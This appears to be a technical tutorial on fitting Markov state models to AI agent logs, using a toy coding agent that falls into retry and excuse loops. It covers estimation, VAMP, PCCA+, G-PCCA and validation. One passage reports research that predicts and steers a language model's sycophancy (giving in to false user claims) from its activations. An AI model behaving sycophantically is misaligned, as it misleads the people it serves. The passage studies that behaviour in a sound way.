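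If the harness always ends a run after 20 identical failures, that rule is part of the agent process and the ending is a real transition, whereas if a human stops a run because it looks stuck, the ending is a cut-off. Such cut-offs do no harm when the Markov property holds, because the next step then depends only on the present state. But if an agent becomes less likely to get unstuck the longer it is stuck, the human is stopping exactly the runs needed to detect this.

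### From counts to probabilities

If the process is Markovian, the probability of the observed transitions under a matrix with entries $p_{ij}$ is proportional to

$$\prod_{i,j} p_{ij}^{\,c_{ij}}$$

The maximum-likelihood estimate is the matrix that makes this product largest, given that each row sums to 1. At the maximum, the ratio $c_{ij}/p_{ij}$ is the same for every entry in a row, so each probability is proportional to its count:

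$$\hat p_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}}{c_i}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j c_{ij}$$

This means dividing each row of counts by its total. Kolloff and Olsson note that people who study molecules rarely use this estimate unmodified, because it is unstable with limited data. These researchers commonly require the matrix to be reversible, so that $\pi_i p_{ij} = \pi_j p_{ji}$ for every pair of states, where $\pi$ is the long-run distribution.

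Requiring reversibility nearly halves the number of free values in the transition matrix, from 9,900 to 5,049 for 100 states. Trendelkamp-Schroer and colleagues tested the benefit on a chain with three states, using 1,000 simulated sequences of 20 steps. The true third eigenvalue was 0.18, and the estimates were 0.18 ± 0.04 with the constraint and 0.07 ± 0.21 without it. The constraint barely improved the estimate of the second eigenvalue, which describes the slowest change. The true value was 0.42, and the estimates were 0.36 ± 0.31 with the constraint and 0.32 ± 0.29 without it.

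For a molecule at equilibrium, the constraint follows from the second law of thermodynamics, since a steady flow around a cycle of states could do work, but no such law applies to agents. Suppose a coding agent always goes from planning to editing to testing and back to planning, and the log contains 100 of each move. The best-fitting reversible matrix assigns probability 0.5 to each direction around the loop, so half the moves it predicts are ones the agent never makes.

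A cruder way to get a reversible matrix is to average the counts in the two directions. This also assumes that the data come from the long-run distribution, which is false if the researcher chose the starting points. For example, a thousand 50-step runs of the four-state agent from plan and another thousand from retry together contain about 96 exits from the stuck pair and 26 entries. Averaging changes both counts to 61, which raises the estimated escape time from 500 steps to 790 and the estimated long-run share of time stuck from 20% to 48%. For agents, the plain row-by-row estimate is the safer default.

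### How uncertain the estimates are

Suppose a log contains 1,000 visits to the retry state, and the next step is another retry 598 times, an excuse 400 times and a plan twice. The estimated probability of moving from retry to plan is 0.002, but the log could easily have contained one such move, or four.

One way to express this uncertainty is Bayesian. The researcher begins with *prior counts* $b_{ij}$, which are imaginary transitions that stand for beliefs held before seeing the data. *Efficient Bayesian estimation of Markov model transition matrices with given stationary distribution* (2013) gives the resulting probability of a matrix, given the counts, as a product of Dirichlet distributions, one for each row:

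$$(p_{i1}, \dots, p_{in}) \sim \text{Dirichlet}(c_{i1} + b_{i1}, \dots, c_{in} + b_{in})$$

A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over lists of positive numbers that sum to 1. The mean of $p_{ij}$ is $(c_{ij} + b_{ij})/(c_i + b_i)$, where $b_{ij}$ is the prior count for each entry and $b_i$ is the total for the row. With one prior count per entry, the 95% interval for the probability of moving from retry to plan runs from 0.0006 to 0.0072, so its upper end is about twelve times its lower end.

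Prior counts can outnumber the observed exits from a mode when those exits are rare. For example, a model might have 100 microstates, half of them outside the mode, and a microstate inside the mode might have two exits in 1,000 observed transitions. One prior count per entry then adds 50 imaginary exits to that microstate's row. If every microstate in the mode has a row like this, the estimated escape time falls from 500 steps to 21. Trendelkamp-Schroer and colleagues therefore emphasise the need for priors that preserve the metastable features of the data.

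The Dirichlet interval also treats the 1,000 visits as independent trials. Steps from the same run of an agent are not independent, because they share a ticket and everything else that the microstates leave out. A *bootstrap* over whole runs takes this into account. The researcher randomly draws as many runs as the data set contains, with repeats allowed, recomputes the matrix, and repeats the process several hundred times. The spread of the results estimates the uncertainty. Drawing single steps instead of whole runs would treat the steps as independent again.

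The bootstrap and Dirichlet intervals can differ a great deal. Suppose there are 40 runs, and all 1,000 visits to retry come from two of them. About 13% of the bootstrap samples will include neither run and so contain no retries. From this, the researcher can tell that the evidence about this mode comes from only two runs, which the Dirichlet interval doesn't show. If agents share an environment, even their runs aren't independent. The study of agent populations pools the tool calls from ten separate worlds, then estimates the chain again within each world to get standard deviations. Resampling can't reveal a mode that none of the runs entered.

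### Why similar steps can hide slow changes

K-means groups steps that look alike, but they may be followed by quite different behaviour. For example, an agent may write "I'll run the tests again" after an edit, or for the twentieth time in a row in a retry loop, and k-means could put both steps in the same cluster.

The four-state agent shows how much this can matter. Suppose the clustering merges act and retry, because both consist of a tool call and a short message, but keeps plan and excuse separate. With plenty of data from the long-run distribution, the estimated one-step matrix is as follows.

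| From | to plan | to merged state | to excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| plan | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| merged state | 0.4 | 0.5196 | 0.0804 |
| excuse | 0 | 0.402 | 0.598 |

With the two kinds of step merged into one state, the model's second eigenvalue is 0.584, so the implied timescale is less than 2 steps, when the true value is 400. A lag of 100 steps raises the estimate only to about 106. The agent still gets stuck as often and for as long as before, but it spends half its time in the merged state, where the model cannot distinguish between its modes. More clusters will not help if the two kinds of step have the same features. If the features differ slightly, the researcher needs a way to give more weight to the differences that last.

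### Time-lagged independent component analysis

*Time-lagged independent component analysis* (TICA) finds the weighted sums of features that change most slowly. Let $x_t$ be the list of features at step $t$, with their averages subtracted. Two tables summarise the data:

$$C_{00} = \text{average of } x_t x_t^\top, \qquad C_{0\tau} = \text{average of } x_t x_{t+\tau}^\top$$

The first describes how the features vary together at one moment, and the second how their present values relate to values $\tau$ steps later. TICA solves

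$$C_{0\tau}\, v = \lambda\, C_{00}\, v$$

Each solution $v$ is a set of weights, and $\lambda$ is the correlation between the weighted sum now and the same sum $\tau$ steps later. The researcher keeps the few sums with the largest $\lambda$ and uses their values at each step to cluster the steps.

Kolloff and Olsson contrast TICA with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of features that vary most, regardless of how fast they change. Consider two features of the four-state agent. The first is 1 when the agent uses a tool (act and retry) and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 when the agent is dealing with a repeated failure (retry and excuse) and 0 otherwise. The first has a variance of 0.25 and the second 0.16, so principal component analysis ranks tool use higher. But tool use has almost no correlation with its value 10 steps later, while repeated failure has a correlation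 of 0.975. TICA therefore ranks repeated failure higher, and clustering on that feature separates the two modes.

In agent runs, unlike most molecular simulations, the slowest features may have little to do with behaviour. If each run deals with a single ticket, the ticket's subject never changes during the run, so it will look like the slowest feature. The length of the transcript and the remaining budget also change slowly. Subtracting each run's average from its features would remove the ticket's subject, but it would also remove any mode that lasted for the whole run. It is better to record runs that include many tickets, or to check that several different tickets appear on both sides of any supposed slow change.

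### VAMP for one-way and changing processes

TICA treats $C_{0\tau}$ as symmetric, which is correct only for reversible processes in their long-run distribution. The *variational approach for Markov processes* (VAMP) drops both conditions. Wu and Noé (2017) introduce it in *Variational approach for learning Markov processes from time series data*. They start with the *Koopman operator*, which takes any quantity $g$ that depends on the state and returns its expected value $\tau$ steps later:

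$$\mathcal{K}_\tau g(x) = \mathbb{E}[\,g(x_{t+\tau}) \mid x_t = x\,]$$

For a process with finitely many states, this is the same averaging that the transition matrix performs on a vector.

Without reversibility, the eigenvalues and eigenvectors can be complex, so VAMP instead finds a function $f$ of the present state and a function $g$ of the later state that correlate as strongly as possible. Their correlation is a *singular value*, which is a real number between 0 and 1 for any process. Each further pair of functions must be uncorrelated with the earlier pairs. For example, if an agent always edits after planning, then "is planning now" and "is editing one step later" form a perfectly correlated pair, even though the agent doesn't stay in either state.

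VAMP also works on non-stationary data, whose distribution changes over time. It measures the variation of $f$ over the steps where the recorded windows begin and that of $g$ over the steps where they end. These two distributions can differ, and neither has to be the long-run distribution. This suits agents, whose runs usually begin in similar states and then spread out. If the transition probabilities themselves change during a run, though, the result describes an average over the recorded windows.

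The *VAMP-2 score* measures how much of this predictability a set of features captures:

$$R_2 = \left\lVert C_{00}^{-1/2}\, C_{0\tau}\, C_{\tau\tau}^{-1/2} \right\rVert_F^2$$

Here $C_{\tau\tau}$ is $C_{00}$ computed on the later steps, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all entries. The two outer factors transform the present and later features so that, within each set, the features have the same scale and are uncorrelated. The product is a matrix of correlations between present and later features, and the score is the sum of its squared singular values. If the features' means are not subtracted, a constant always contributes 1 to the score.

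For the four-state agent at a lag of 10, the division into {plan, act} and {retry, excuse} scores 1.95. Keeping all four states separate also scores 1.95, because at this lag the agent's starting state within a pair no longer affects where it ends up. Merging only act and retry is a bad clustering, and it scores 1.24. A researcher can therefore use the score to compare features or numbers of clusters. The comparison needs data that were not used to fit the model, because adding features never lowers the score on the fitting data. For agents, this means holding out whole runs, because neighbouring steps are too similar to provide an independent test.

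VAMP has two disadvantages for finding modes. First, Kolloff and Olsson note that singular values don't convert into implied timescales, so the researcher still has to estimate a transition matrix from the chosen features and compute its eigenvalues. Second, a high score means that the future is predictable, but the agent may still be moving between states. A rigid cycle of planning, editing and testing has singular values of 1, just like a permanent mode. A longer lag helps if the cycle is irregular enough that the agent's current step no longer predicts its step after the lag.

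### VAMPnets

Mardt and colleagues use the VAMP-2 score to train a neural network, which they call a *VAMPnet*, to map features directly to states. Two copies of the network take as input the system's features at steps $t$ and $t+\tau$. For each step, the network outputs positive numbers that sum to 1, which can be read as the probabilities of being in each of a few states. Training adjusts the network to raise the score, so it can group steps that look different and separate steps that look alike, as long as their inputs differ in some way.

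In one test, a simulated particle moved between two wells for 50,000 steps, and the network used five states to describe its position. The states gave the most detail in the region between the wells, where small differences in position determine the particle's future. In a coding agent, the corresponding steps would be those at which a run gets stuck or recovers. Such steps are rare in most logs, and a flexible network can easily memorise them. Mardt and colleagues trained the network 100 times for each result, holding out a different random tenth of the data each time.

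The matrix that a VAMPnet produces may also contain negative entries, in which case it isn't a valid transition matrix. Kolloff and Olsson describe a later version that prevents this.

### Predictive macrostates from a language model's activations

If features are trained to make their next values easy to predict, instead of with the VAMP-2 score, they may collapse to the same constant value in every state. The prediction is then perfect but useless, as Noé, Tkatchenko and colleagues (2019) explain in *Machine learning for molecular simulation*.

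Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, use a version of this approach that is meant to avoid the collapse. Their method, RET, reads the activations $x_t$ of one middle layer for all the tokens so far. An encoder $f$ compresses them into a *macrostate* of 128 numbers, and a predictor $T$ estimates the next macrostate from the present one. Training minimises

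$$\lVert T(f(x_t)) - \bar f(x_{t+1}) \rVert_1$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute errors and $\bar f$ is a second encoder whose parameters are a slowly moving average of those of $f$. Because the target changes slowly and training doesn't adjust it directly, the two encoders need not settle on a constant. In the experiments they didn't. Depending on the settings, the macrostates varied along the equivalent of 19 to 84 independent directions.

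Ustaomeroglu and Qu then took the macrostates of the language model GPT-OSS-20B as it solved mathematics problems and sorted them into 64 clusters with K-means. They did the same with the raw activations, a principal component analysis of them, and the features from two sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The second autoencoder was also trained to favour features that change slowly. The table gives the average number of tokens before the cluster changes, and $R^2$, the share of the variation in the next value that the present value predicts on new data.

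| Description | Tokens per stay in a cluster | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 1.33 | 0.620 |
| Principal components | 1.31 | 0.720 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.36 | 0.490 |
| Slow sparse autoencoder | 3.07 | 0.610 |
| RET macrostates | 4.05 | 0.908 |

When raw activations are clustered, the assigned cluster changes at three out of four tokens and mostly follows individual words. RET clusters more often match phases such as setting up the problem, doing algebra or checking a result. RET's higher $R^2$ is less impressive than it looks, because each description is tested only on predicting itself, which is exactly what RET is trained to do. RET's encoder also uses the whole text so far, but a simpler encoder that uses only the current token's activations still reached an $R^2$ of 0.883 and stayed in each cluster for an average of 3.24 tokens, so most of the improvement comes from the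 training objective.

The clusters are only moderately reproducible. Ustaomeroglu and Qu merged the 64 clusters into 12 groups and repeated the clustering with identical settings. Agreement with the first result was 0.61, on a scale where 1 is identical and 0 is no better than chance. With newly trained encoders, agreement was 0.49 to 0.55. Anyone who builds a transition matrix on such states should therefore repeat the whole procedure several times and check that the escape times agree.

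Macrostates that predict their own future also may not separate the behaviour of interest. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried to predict sycophancy from the first 5–10% of a response. They counted a model as sycophantic if it gave in to a user's false claim or abandoned its assigned position in a debate. The standard macrostates predicted sycophancy better than chance, but macrostates trained partly on labelled examples of it did clearly better.

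Some evidence suggests that the clusters influence what the model does. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu pushed the activations towards a cluster associated with resolving ambiguity, the text contained at least one extra sign of hesitation or checking for 30 of 33 prompts. The best result with a sparse autoencoder was 20. Pushing the activations failed when the target behaviour was already implausible, such as adding the numbers from 1 to 61 one by one.

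The main limitation for studying persistent modes in agents is the timescale. Even the 12 merged groups last only about 12 tokens on average, and the training objective extends only one token ahead. The predictability test also assumes that the model always picks its most likely token. The experiments covered text generation, mostly in mathematics, so they don't show whether the macrostates would capture a retry loop lasting hundreds of tool calls.

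### Learned Koopman models

Another approach, the *Koopman autoencoder*, uses continuous states instead of discrete ones. It learns an encoder, a matrix $A$ that moves the encoded state forward one step, and a decoder that turns the result back into observable quantities. As with a transition matrix, an eigenvalue of $A$ close to 1 indicates a slow change.

Majumdar, Salamati and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Metastable Dynamics*, apply this to retry storms in computer servers. When a server is slow, its clients resend their requests, which adds load and slows it further. They fit the model to the queue length and waiting time, averaged over many simulated runs. The largest eigenvalue rises towards 1 as the rate of requests approaches the server's capacity. It is 0.9973 when the server handles the oldest request first and 0.9915 when it handles the newest first. The queue recovers faster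 in the second case.

Majumdar and colleagues also trained a model on simulations a tenth as long and got an eigenvalue of 0.9947, compared with 0.9973 for the longer simulations. They reasonably take this as a sign that the metastability is still visible. But the implied timescale is about 188 steps for the shorter simulations and 370 for the longer ones. If the two models describe the same server with the same sampling interval, using shorter simulations roughly halved the estimated timescale.

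Their theory assumes that the process reaches the same long-run distribution from every starting point, so it doesn't cover agents with permanent traps. Averaging over runs also hides differences between them that matter for agents. If half of the runs are stuck and half are working, the average describes a half-stuck agent, which matches none of the runs.

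## Grouping states into behavioural modes

An estimated transition matrix may have hundreds of microstates, and a single behavioural mode may span dozens of them. *Perron cluster cluster analysis* (PCCA) groups the microstates into modes using the leading eigenvectors of the matrix. "Perron" refers to the eigenvalue 1, which every transition matrix has. Deuflhard, Huisinga and colleagues developed the method to find the long-lived shapes of molecules (*Identification of Almost Invariant Aggregates in Reversible Nearly Uncoupled Markov Chains*, 1998).

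K-means groups steps that look alike into microstates, and PCCA then groups microstates that lead to the same places over long times. PCCA can identify these groups because, when modes are only weakly connected, microstates in the same mode have nearly equal entries in each leading eigenvector. It cannot separate productive edits from hopeless retries within a microstate, because it has to place each microstate as a whole.

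### From signs to membership degrees

The original PCCA uses only the signs of the eigenvector entries. In the four-state agent's second eigenvector, $(1, 1, -4, -4)$, the signs separate plan and act from retry and excuse.

Eigenvector signs are less reliable for microstates that lie between modes. Suppose the agent has a fifth state, *reread*, in which it rereads the error log, and it passes through this state whenever it changes mode. It enters reread with probability 0.001 per step from plan or act and 0.004 from retry or excuse, then goes to plan or retry with equal probability. The second eigenvalue is still about 0.9975, and the eigenvector is about $(1, 1, -4, -4, -1.5)$. The sign rule puts reread in the stuck mode, although the agent is equally likely to go from reread to the work mode. If both modes were equally common, the entry for reread would be near zero, and a few extra observed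 transitions could change its sign. *Coarse-graining with PCCA+*, a documentation page for the deeptime software library, gives this instability as the reason for a newer version of the method.

That version is PCCA+, which Deuflhard and Weber, in *Robust Perron Cluster Analysis in Conformation Dynamics*, present as a more robust algorithm. It gives each microstate a *membership degree* in every mode. Let $X$ be the table with one row per microstate and one column per leading eigenvector. PCCA+ looks for a square matrix $A$ such that

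$$\chi = XA$$

has no negative entries and each of its rows sums to 1. For the four-state agent, this gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -4 \\ 1 & -4 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & -0.2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Plan and act belong entirely to the working mode, and retry and excuse entirely to the stuck mode. The same $A$ turns the row for reread, $(1, -1.5)$, into $(0.5, 0.5)$. Reread therefore belongs equally to both modes, which fits a state that leads to each equally often.

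With three modes, each microstate has two informative eigenvector entries, which give its coordinates in a plane. The modes appear as three clumps near the corners of a triangle, with transitional microstates in between. A microstate's membership degrees describe its position relative to the corners. To find the corners, PCCA+ starts from the most distant points, a step that *Identification of kinetic order parameters for non-equilibrium dynamics* (2018) calls the "inner simplex" algorithm.

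Many choices of $A$ usually satisfy the two conditions, so PCCA+ adjusts $A$ to bring the memberships as close as possible to 0 or 1. Frank, Sikorski and Röblitz note in *Spectral clustering of Markov chain transition matrices with complex eigenvalues* (2022) that this search finds only a local optimum. A researcher should therefore check that different starting guesses lead to the same modes.

### The reduced matrix

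The memberships also give a small transition matrix between the modes. If $\Lambda$ is the diagonal matrix of the leading eigenvalues, the reduced matrix is

$$P_c = A^{-1} \Lambda A$$

With the eigenvalues 1 and 0.9975 and the matrix $A$ above, the result is as follows.

| From | to working mode | to stuck mode |
|---|---|---|
| working mode | 0.9995 | 0.0005 |
| stuck mode | 0.002 | 0.998 |

These are the exit probabilities of the original four-state agent. The reduction loses nothing about movement between modes because the agent is *lumpable* with respect to the two sets. A Markov chain is lumpable for a given division into sets if all states in the same set have the same total probability of moving to each other set. In symbols, for any sets $B$ and $C$ and any two states $i$ and $i'$ in $B$,

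$$\sum_{j \in C} p_{ij} = \sum_{j \in C} p_{i'j}$$

The probability of moving to the stuck pair is $0.0005 + 0$ from plan and $0 + 0.0005$ from act. The probability of moving to the working pair is 0.002 from either retry or excuse. So if we know the agent's current mode, also knowing its exact state doesn't help us predict its next mode.

If the agent could leave the stuck mode only from retry, with probability 0.004, the average chance of leaving would still be about 0.002 per step. But the chain would no longer be lumpable, since an agent at excuse could not leave on the next step. The agent switches between retry and excuse so often that which one it started in would matter little after a few steps. Real modes are usually lumpable only in this approximate sense.

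The reread state shows why it helps to keep the membership degrees. *Markov State Modeling of Sliding Friction* (2016) uses a common last step, assigning each microstate to the mode where its membership is largest. If a researcher assigns reread to the stuck mode this way and counts one-step transitions between the two sets, half of the agents that go from work to reread return to work on the next step, and each is counted as entering and leaving the stuck mode. The estimated chance of leaving the stuck mode doubles to about 0.004 per step, which suggests an escape time of 250 steps when a truly stuck agent needs 500. The formula $A^{-1}\Lambda A$ keeps the eigenvalue 0.9975 and again gives exit probabilities of about 0.0005 and 0.002 per step.

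The same effect occurs with drug molecules, which often bind again just after detaching from their target because they are still close to it. *Computing the minimal rebinding effect for non-reversible processes* (Röhl, Weber and Fackeldey, 2020) treats this as a short-term memory and measures it by how much the memberships overlap. When memberships overlap, the entries of $P_c$ are no longer probabilities of moving between definite sets, and some can be negative.

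### How many modes?

PCCA+ needs to know the number of modes in advance. The usual guide is the spectral gap, but the size of a gap between eigenvalues depends on the lag time. Allefeld, Atmanspacher and Wackermann (2009), in *Mental States as Macrostates Emerging from EEG Dynamics*, compare implied timescales instead. If $T(k)$ is the $k$-th longest timescale, their *timescale separation factor* is

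$$F(k) = \frac{T(k)}{T(k+1)}$$

and they choose the $k$ for which it is largest. They exclude $k = 1$, because the first timescale is always infinite. For a Markov chain this ratio is the same at every lag time. The four-state agent has timescales of 400, 0.6 and 0.13 steps after the infinite one, so $F(2)$ is about 650 and $F(3)$ about 5. The choice of two modes is clear.

Other processes can reasonably be divided into more than one number of modes. Allefeld and colleagues simulated a noisy particle with four resting places, one in each quarter of a plane. The particle crossed the plane more easily in one direction than in the other. The factor was 5.02 for four modes and 4.55 for two. Each of the two larger modes combined two of the smaller ones.

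Something similar could happen inside an agent's stuck mode. Suppose the mode contains two loops, one in which the agent reruns the tests and one in which it reruns the installer, and the agent switches loops with probability 0.02 per step. The slow timescales are then 400 and about 23 steps, and all the others are below one step. $F(2)$ is about 17 and $F(3)$ about 38. The larger factor favours three modes, which is the better description for a tester who wants to know which command the agent will be running ten steps from now. Over a few hundred steps, an agent that stays stuck switches loops several times, and two modes are enough. At a lag of 100 steps, the third eigenvalue is 0.014, so the two loops are practically indistinguishable. A researcher can't determine from the separation factor which timescale matters, because that depends on how long the agent's jobs are and how serious each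 kind of failure is.

Sometimes there is no clear gap. Allefeld and colleagues analysed 71 minutes of brain recordings from a patient with frequent short epileptic seizures. When they described the signal by both the strength and the spatial pattern of its oscillations, the largest separation factor was 4.23, for two modes, which corresponded closely to normal activity and seizures. When they used only the spatial pattern, the largest factor fell to 1.21, for six modes, and was hardly above the others. The six groups still had some meaning, since two occurred mainly during seizures, but there was little reason to prefer six groups to five or seven.

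An agent's timescales would have no clear gap if its habits typically lasted 10, 20, 40, 80 steps and so on. Wherever the researcher draws the line, the slowest change inside a mode takes about half as long as the fastest change between modes. The agent then often leaves a mode while its behaviour still depends on how it entered, so the reduced matrix predicts poorly what it does next. It is more honest to report the whole series of timescales, and to show how the groups split as the number of modes increases, than to pick one number of modes.

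Another criterion is *crispness*, which measures how close the memberships are to 0 or 1. With a weight $w_i$ for each microstate, such as its long-run probability, the crispness of $k$ modes is

$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{\sum_i w_i\, \chi_j(i)^2}{\sum_i w_i\, \chi_j(i)}$$

Crispness equals 1 if no microstate is shared between modes. Frank and colleagues suggest choosing the number of modes that maximises it. But crispness measures only how sharp the borders between modes are, and an agent may leave a sharply separated mode quickly. For the four-state agent, crispness is exactly 1 for two modes and almost 1 for three. The three-mode grouping treats retry and excuse as separate modes, although the agent stays in each for only two or three steps on average. The diagonal of the reduced matrix gives the probability of staying in a mode at each step, which is only 0.598 for these two.

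### A loop that looks like three modes

So far the leading eigenvalues have all been real, but agents often work in cycles, which can make the eigenvalues complex. For example, an agent might have three states: plan, edit and test. At each step it moves to the next state in the cycle with probability 0.99. Otherwise it jumps to one of the three states at random, possibly the one it is already in.

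$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.0033 & 0.9933 & 0.0033 \\ 0.0033 & 0.0033 & 0.9933 \\ 0.9933 & 0.0033 & 0.0033 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 1 and the complex pair $-0.495 \pm 0.857i$. Multiplying by either complex eigenvalue rotates a pattern by a third of a turn and shrinks it by 1%. Their modulus, or distance from zero, is 0.99, so the formula $-\tau/\ln|\lambda|$ gives an implied timescale of about 100 steps.

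The agent leaves each state after about one step, and its only persistent behaviour is the loop as a whole. A researcher who counts eigenvalues with modulus near 1 would instead report three modes that last about 100 steps. The timing of the loop is what stays partly predictable for that long. If the agent is planning now, it has a 58% chance of planning 99 steps later, compared with 33% if the timing had become unpredictable.

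Some lag times make the mistake harder to notice. At a lag of three steps, the agent has usually gone round the cycle exactly once, so it is in the same state as before with probability 98%. All three eigenvalues are now real and positive (1, 0.97 and 0.97), and the matrix looks like that of an agent with three persistent modes. At a lag of four steps, that probability drops to 1.3%. Comparing several lags that are not multiples of one another, and checking how long the agent stays in each state without interruption, can therefore expose the mistake.

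Allefeld and colleagues ran into this problem with real data. Their first analysis of the brain recordings suggested three modes, but the signal jumped rapidly between all three during seizures because they had divided up a single oscillation. They got one seizure mode after replacing the raw signal with a more slowly changing description of the oscillation's size and direction. A comparable remedy for an agent would be to describe each step by the last several actions, or by the number of times the current sequence has repeated.

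Complex eigenvalues can come from slow cycling between modes as well as from a fast loop. Frank and colleagues give an example with six states in three pairs. The process stays in each pair for about 34 steps and then usually moves to the next pair in a fixed order, so the three pairs are true modes. The leading eigenvalues are 1 and $0.9557 \pm 0.0177i$. The two cases differ in how long a pattern takes to rotate once compared with how long it takes to fade. In the plan–edit–test loop, a rotation takes 3 steps and the pattern fades over 100. In the six-state example, a rotation would take about 340 steps, but the pattern fades over about 22. Eigenvalues close to 1 therefore indicate modes, while those close to the unit circle but far from 1 indicate loops.

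### Making the matrix reversible

Allefeld and colleagues avoid complex eigenvalues by counting each transition in both directions. They argue that this is harmless for finding modes, because the tendency to stay in a region doesn't depend on the direction of time. In the three-state cycle, counting both directions removes the false modes at a lag of one step. The eigenvalues become 1, −0.495 and −0.495, and the last two have a timescale of under two steps. But the method also removes all information about the loop's direction, and the false modes remain at a lag of three steps.

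Making the chain reversible can also shift the borders between modes. In *Spectral Clustering for Non-reversible Markov Chains*, Fackeldey, Sikorski and Weber (2018) studied a network of nine states with three modes and one-way connections between them. After they made it reversible, PCCA+ gave one state equal membership in two modes, although its connections with the two modes differed. Counting transitions in both directions is reasonable for getting a first list of modes from long-run data, but it is a poor basis for deciding which steps lead into or out of a mode. It also distorts the escape times if the researcher chose where the runs started.

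### G-PCCA and Schur vectors

*Generalised PCCA* (G-PCCA, also written GenPCCA) works with the one-way matrix directly. Weber and Fackeldey (2015), in *G-PCCA*, replaced the eigenvectors with real *Schur vectors*, which exist for every transition matrix. PCCA+ doesn't need each column of $X$ to be an eigenvector. It is enough that applying $P$ to any column gives a combination of the same columns:

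$$PX = X\Lambda$$

In this case, $\Lambda$ doesn't have to be diagonal. A real eigenvalue takes up a single diagonal entry, and a complex pair takes up a block of two rows and two columns. For the three-state cycle, with all states weighted equally,

$$\Lambda = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.495 & -0.857 \\ 0 & 0.857 & -0.495 \end{pmatrix}$$

The lower block describes the rotation using only real numbers. The two vectors behind it must stay together, which rules out any number of groups that would separate them. The rest of the procedure is the same as in PCCA+, where one finds $A$, computes the memberships $XA$, and obtains the reduced matrix $A^{-1}\Lambda A$. Fackeldey and colleagues prove that reducing the matrix and then taking $k$ steps gives the same result as taking $k$ steps and then reducing.

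Frank and colleagues found a simpler way to get a suitable $X$. They use the real and imaginary parts of the complex eigenvectors as separate columns, and prove that this leads to the same optimisation problem as G-PCCA whenever the matrix has a full set of eigenvectors.

G-PCCA also works with any positive weighting of the states, such as one based on where runs begin, so it doesn't need a long-run distribution that gives every state a positive share. This is useful for agents that finish their tasks, because their long-run distribution puts all its weight on the "finished" state. Biologists also need to model one-way processes, and *CellRank for directed single-cell fate mapping* uses G-PCCA to group cell states in a chain that isn't reversible.

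The researcher still has to decide which Schur vectors to keep. Fackeldey and colleagues describe two options. Keeping those whose eigenvalues are closest to 1 gives modes, and keeping those whose eigenvalues are closest to the unit circle gives groups that follow one another in a cycle. For the three-state agent, the eigenvalue pair $-0.495 \pm 0.857i$ is far from 1, so the first option correctly gives a single mode. The second gives three groups, and the reduced matrix is the same as the original. Its diagonal entries are 0.0033, so the groups are clearly not persistent.

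Frank and colleagues show how much the choice matters when a process has loops within loops. Their example has three loops of three states each. From the first state of a loop, the process continues round the loop with probability $x$, and otherwise moves to the first state of the next loop. The table gives the leading complex pair and the groups they found with each option.

| $x$ | Eigenvalues kept | Leading pair | Groups |
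|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | largest modulus | $-0.5 \pm 0.866i$ | three positions in the cycle |
| 0.9 | largest real part | $0.948 \pm 0.028i$ | the three loops |
| 0.1 | largest modulus | $-0.5 \pm 0.866i$ | three positions in the cycle |
| 0.1 | largest real part | $0.295 \pm 0.113i$ | no clear groups |

With $x = 0.9$ the process spends about 28 steps in a loop before it moves on, and with $x = 0.1$ it spends just over one. A method for finding an agent's persistent habits should distinguish these two cases, but sorting by modulus gives the same groups for both.

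Fackeldey and colleagues also tried G-PCCA on eye movements, grouping the points that people looked at in a picture. In Hokusai's *The Great Wave*, G-PCCA put each boat in its own group, while PCCA+ on the reversible version split the front boat between two groups. This result is encouraging, but the researchers judged the groups by eye. They also chose a number of groups close to the number of objects the experimenter saw in the picture, a choice they call subjective.

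### Finding weak cycles

G-PCCA can find a cycle if the process follows it with high probability. *Mixed-Integer Programming for Cycle Detection in Non-reversible Markov Processes* (Beckenbach, Eifler and colleagues, 2016) describes a method for finding weaker cycles. For example, a coding agent might spend hundreds of steps working, then retrying, then rewriting the tests, but follow this order only slightly more often than the reverse.

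Their method, *cycle clustering*, uses the *net flow* from one set of states $B$ to another set $C$:

$$f(B, C) = \sum_{i \in B,\, j \in C} (\pi_i p_{ij} - \pi_j p_{ji})$$

The net flux from $B$ to $C$ is the long-run share of steps that go from $B$ to $C$, minus the share that go back. For a reversible process it is always zero. In the three-state cycle it is 0.33 from each state to the next. In the six-state example of Frank and colleagues, it is only about 0.006 from each mode to the next, because the process rarely changes mode.

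In cycle clustering, the researcher chooses the number of sets, and an optimisation program divides the states among them and arranges the sets in a circle. The program maximises the total net flow around the circle, plus a small bonus for steps that stay within a set. Without the bonus, it could assign any state that carries no net flow to any set. The search takes much more computation than finding eigenvectors, and in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the number of states. In a simulated network of three genes that switch one another off in turn, Beckenbach and colleagues report that cycle clustering found the most productive cycle and outperformed the classical eigenvector methods.

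Cycle clustering needs at least three sets. If two sets contain all the states, then in the long run the agent must move from the first to the second as often as it moves back, so the net flow between them is zero. A two-mode summary of an agent therefore always looks reversible, even if the agent cycles through states within each mode.

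## Testing whether the fitted model describes the agent

A researcher can compute a transition matrix, its eigenvalues and a set of modes from any log, even if the agent is far from Markovian in the chosen states. The matrix will match the transitions at the lag time used to fit it, but its predictions for longer times may be badly wrong. People who build MSMs of molecules use two standard tests. One checks whether the implied timescales stay the same as the lag time grows. The other checks whether multiplying the matrix by itself gives the matrix estimated directly from the data at a longer lag.

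### Implied timescales at longer lags

A true Markov chain has the same implied timescales at every lag. The researcher therefore estimates the transition matrix at several lags, plots the timescales and, if they level off, picks a lag from the flat part.

The bad clustering, which merges the four-state coding agent's act and retry states, fails this test. Its slowest timescale should be 400 steps. With unlimited data, it comes out as follows:

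| Lag (steps) | Implied timescale (steps) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 14 |
| 100 | 106 |
| 400 | 236 |
| 1,000 | 313 |
| 2,000 | 351 |

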